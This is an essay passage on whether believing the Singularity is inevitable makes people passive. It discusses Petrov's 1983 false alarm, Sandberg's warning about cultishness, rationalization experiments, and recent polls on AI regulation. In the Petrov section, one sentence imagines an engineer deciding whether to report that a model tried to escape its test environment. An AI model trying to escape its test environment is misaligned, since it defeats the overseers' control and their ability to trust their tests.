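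He gave a similar warning about effects too small to notice. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current on a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses leave all the victims in agony. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody has done anything wrong. Progress in AI is also the sum of many small improvements, most of which would hardly be missed on their own.

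Multiplying tiny chances by huge stakes is open to a serious objection. If a large enough prize could outweigh any improbability, a stranger could demand your savings by promising to save a trillion lives, and you would have to pay unless you were extraordinarily sure the promise was false. Many philosophers think something has gone wrong by that point, though they disagree about what. A chance of 1 in 14,000 is not small enough to raise this problem, since people fasten seat belts against smaller risks on every journey. The objection has more force when the stakes include everyone who might live over billions of years, and when the chance is a guess that no evidence can correct. The calculation can then give equally large totals for several causes, so it no longer helps anyone choose among them.

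### Stanislav Petrov

Most people have about the same influence, but a few have far more. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was not certain, but he thought a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. He was right, and the satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

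Petrov's decision may have prevented a nuclear war. He later suggested that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to follow orders, might have reported an attack. If so, the outcome depended on Petrov being on duty that night. The case also counts against the idea that large forces always overwhelm individual choices, because both countries had spent decades preparing for this war and one man's doubts about a computer warning may have kept them out of it.

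But nobody knows whether a war would have followed if Petrov had reported an attack. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and the country's leaders would have had to order a launch within minutes, while ground radar showed no missiles. His story also gives no estimate of how often one person is decisive, because people remember him for how close the danger seemed and forget the officers whose judgement on other nights made no difference.

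Petrov had influence because of his post. An engineer deciding whether to report that a model has tried to escape its test environment might be in a similar position, but most people who worry about the Singularity are not. Petrov also did not stop or redirect a technology, since the two countries kept their missiles and went on improving them. He may have prevented a catastrophe of the kind that Clemmensen and Yudkowsky thought could come before the Singularity. A careless officer in his post could have started a war, which is a good reason not to build systems that depend on a single person.

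People rarely know in advance that they will have to make such a decision, so preparing for one may have some value. Suppose that 10,000 people hold posts in which it could happen and that ten of them will face it, so each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If thinking about the danger beforehand raises the chance of choosing well by 20 percentage points, each person's preparation has a 1 in 5,000 chance of changing a critical decision. Together, the 10,000 would make two more good decisions on average. Petrov's doubts about the satellite system were useful because he already had them when the alarm went off.

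### The professor who thought of retiring

People may stop preparing if they believe the outcome is settled. In December 1996 Anders Sandberg warned an online discussion list that the idea of the Singularity could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky (1997), in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, recalled finding this incredible. He thought the Singularity let people stop worrying about the far future and concentrate on the near term, which made their present work more worthwhile.

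Then a professor who had read and liked one of Yudkowsky's essays on the Singularity remarked, "Perhaps I'll retire, since everything I do is going to be obsoleted anyway." The professor was working on more efficient chickens. Yudkowsky asked whether this work was useful now, and whether feeding more people might help bring about the Singularity. The professor agreed and decided not to retire. Yudkowsky conceded that Sandberg had been right and asked the list how to present the idea without having this effect.

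This is one anecdote, and the professor may not have been entirely serious. One reply was also enough to change the professor's mind, so the passivity was not very firm. The remark did make some sense. If machines will do all research in 20 years, a project that pays off in 5 years keeps most of its value, while one that pays off in 30 may have none. That is a reason to prefer quicker projects, but not to stop working.

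Sandberg later explained that the meaning of "Singularity" that worried him most was the one in which people become, or give way to, something beyond understanding. He said that discussions of it tend to end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, and that many people come to see it as an all-powerful destiny and feel helpless. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, one of the commentators Hanson had invited, quoted this in 1998. He concluded that if people postpone thinking about the path to the Singularity because the subject is too frightening or too silly, they will lose their chance to stay in control.

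Broderick's point holds even if nobody can steer the Singularity now. A person who could act in ten years, but needs five years of study first, can neglect the subject for five years without losing anything that can't be recovered. After that, each year of neglect reduces what the person could have done. But nobody knows when the chance to act will come, so nobody can tell when the five years are up.

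### What people make of a certainty

Psychologists have studied a related effect, in which people come to approve of things they think are bound to happen. For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the 2000 American presidential election. They varied how likely respondents thought it was that George W. Bush or Al Gore would win, then asked how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans liked either candidate more when his chances seemed better, even the one they opposed. From this and a second study, Kay and colleagues concluded that people adjust their preferences in this way only when they have an emotional stake in the outcome.

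Certainty seems to have a different effect from high probability. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) reports two studies of how people respond to restrictions on their freedom. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some then read that the lower limits would definitely come into force, and others that they probably would but officials might still vote them down. Compared with a control group, people who thought the change was certain supported it more, and people who thought it could still fail supported it less. Laurin's explanation is that when nothing can be done, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall", but a chance of winning motivates people to fight.

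This reaction has limits. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people favoured restrictive policies when nobody had drawn their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare. People who notice what they are losing and have time to think about it are more likely to object. The reaction also depends on timing. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin reports three field studies in which people became more favourable to a change they already expected once it took effect. The changes included a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco and a smoking ban in Ontario.

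If these results carry over to AI, people who hear that superintelligence is certain will like it more and resist it less, while people who hear that it is likely but avoidable will resist it more. Opposition would also fade after superintelligence arrived, so opponents who waited until then might find fewer allies. But speed limits and water bottles matter far less than the Singularity, which some people expect to kill them. The experiments also measured opinions, not behavior, and many social psychology findings from those years have failed to replicate. The field studies, one of which Laurin registered in advance, are somewhat better evidence than the laboratory ones.

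### Belief in inevitable AI

There is less evidence about AI itself. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often spoke as if the development of AI were unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that pausing it was not feasible. The paper attributes his argument to a belief in inevitability, and says this belief leads him to expect no law that would slow or meaningfully shape AI.

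The second claim goes too far. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent body, so Blumenthal had not given up on shaping the technology, whatever he thought about a pause. A reader also can't tell from a transcript whether a senator rejects a pause because he thinks AI is inevitable, or calls AI inevitable because he has other reasons for rejecting a pause.

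*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues more broadly that several camps treat AI's course as fixed and so see too few options. People worried about extinction ask for centralised control, enthusiasts for speed reject regulation, and some academic critics consider reform futile. The paper interprets what the camps have written and does not measure how those writings affect what readers believe or do.

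Most Americans still care how AI is developed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published about a week earlier, 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

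An older survey offers a rough check on whether people who expect superhuman AI give up on regulating it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers 2,000 American adults. About 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five years and about three-quarters wanted strong regulation, so at least 24 per cent must have held both views. People can therefore expect superhuman AI soon and still want the government to control it. But a person can expect it within five years without thinking it inevitable, and the institute campaigns for the regulation it asked about.

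UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, randomly assigned people to read that AI threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read nothing about dates. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn". If a difference of 34 years barely changes how alarmed people are, a claim of inevitability might not change much either. But all three dated groups read that the technology was coming, so the experiment could not test whether people react differently when it is described as certain rather than probable, the distinction that mattered in the study of speed limits.

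No published survey or experiment seems to have directly tested whether believing that AI is inevitable makes people less willing to regulate it. Researchers could test this by telling one group that superintelligence is certain, another that it is likely but that governments could still prevent it, and a third nothing about its chances. They could then ask all the participants what they think of regulation and give them an easy way to write to a representative. If Laurin and colleagues are right, the second group would write the most letters.
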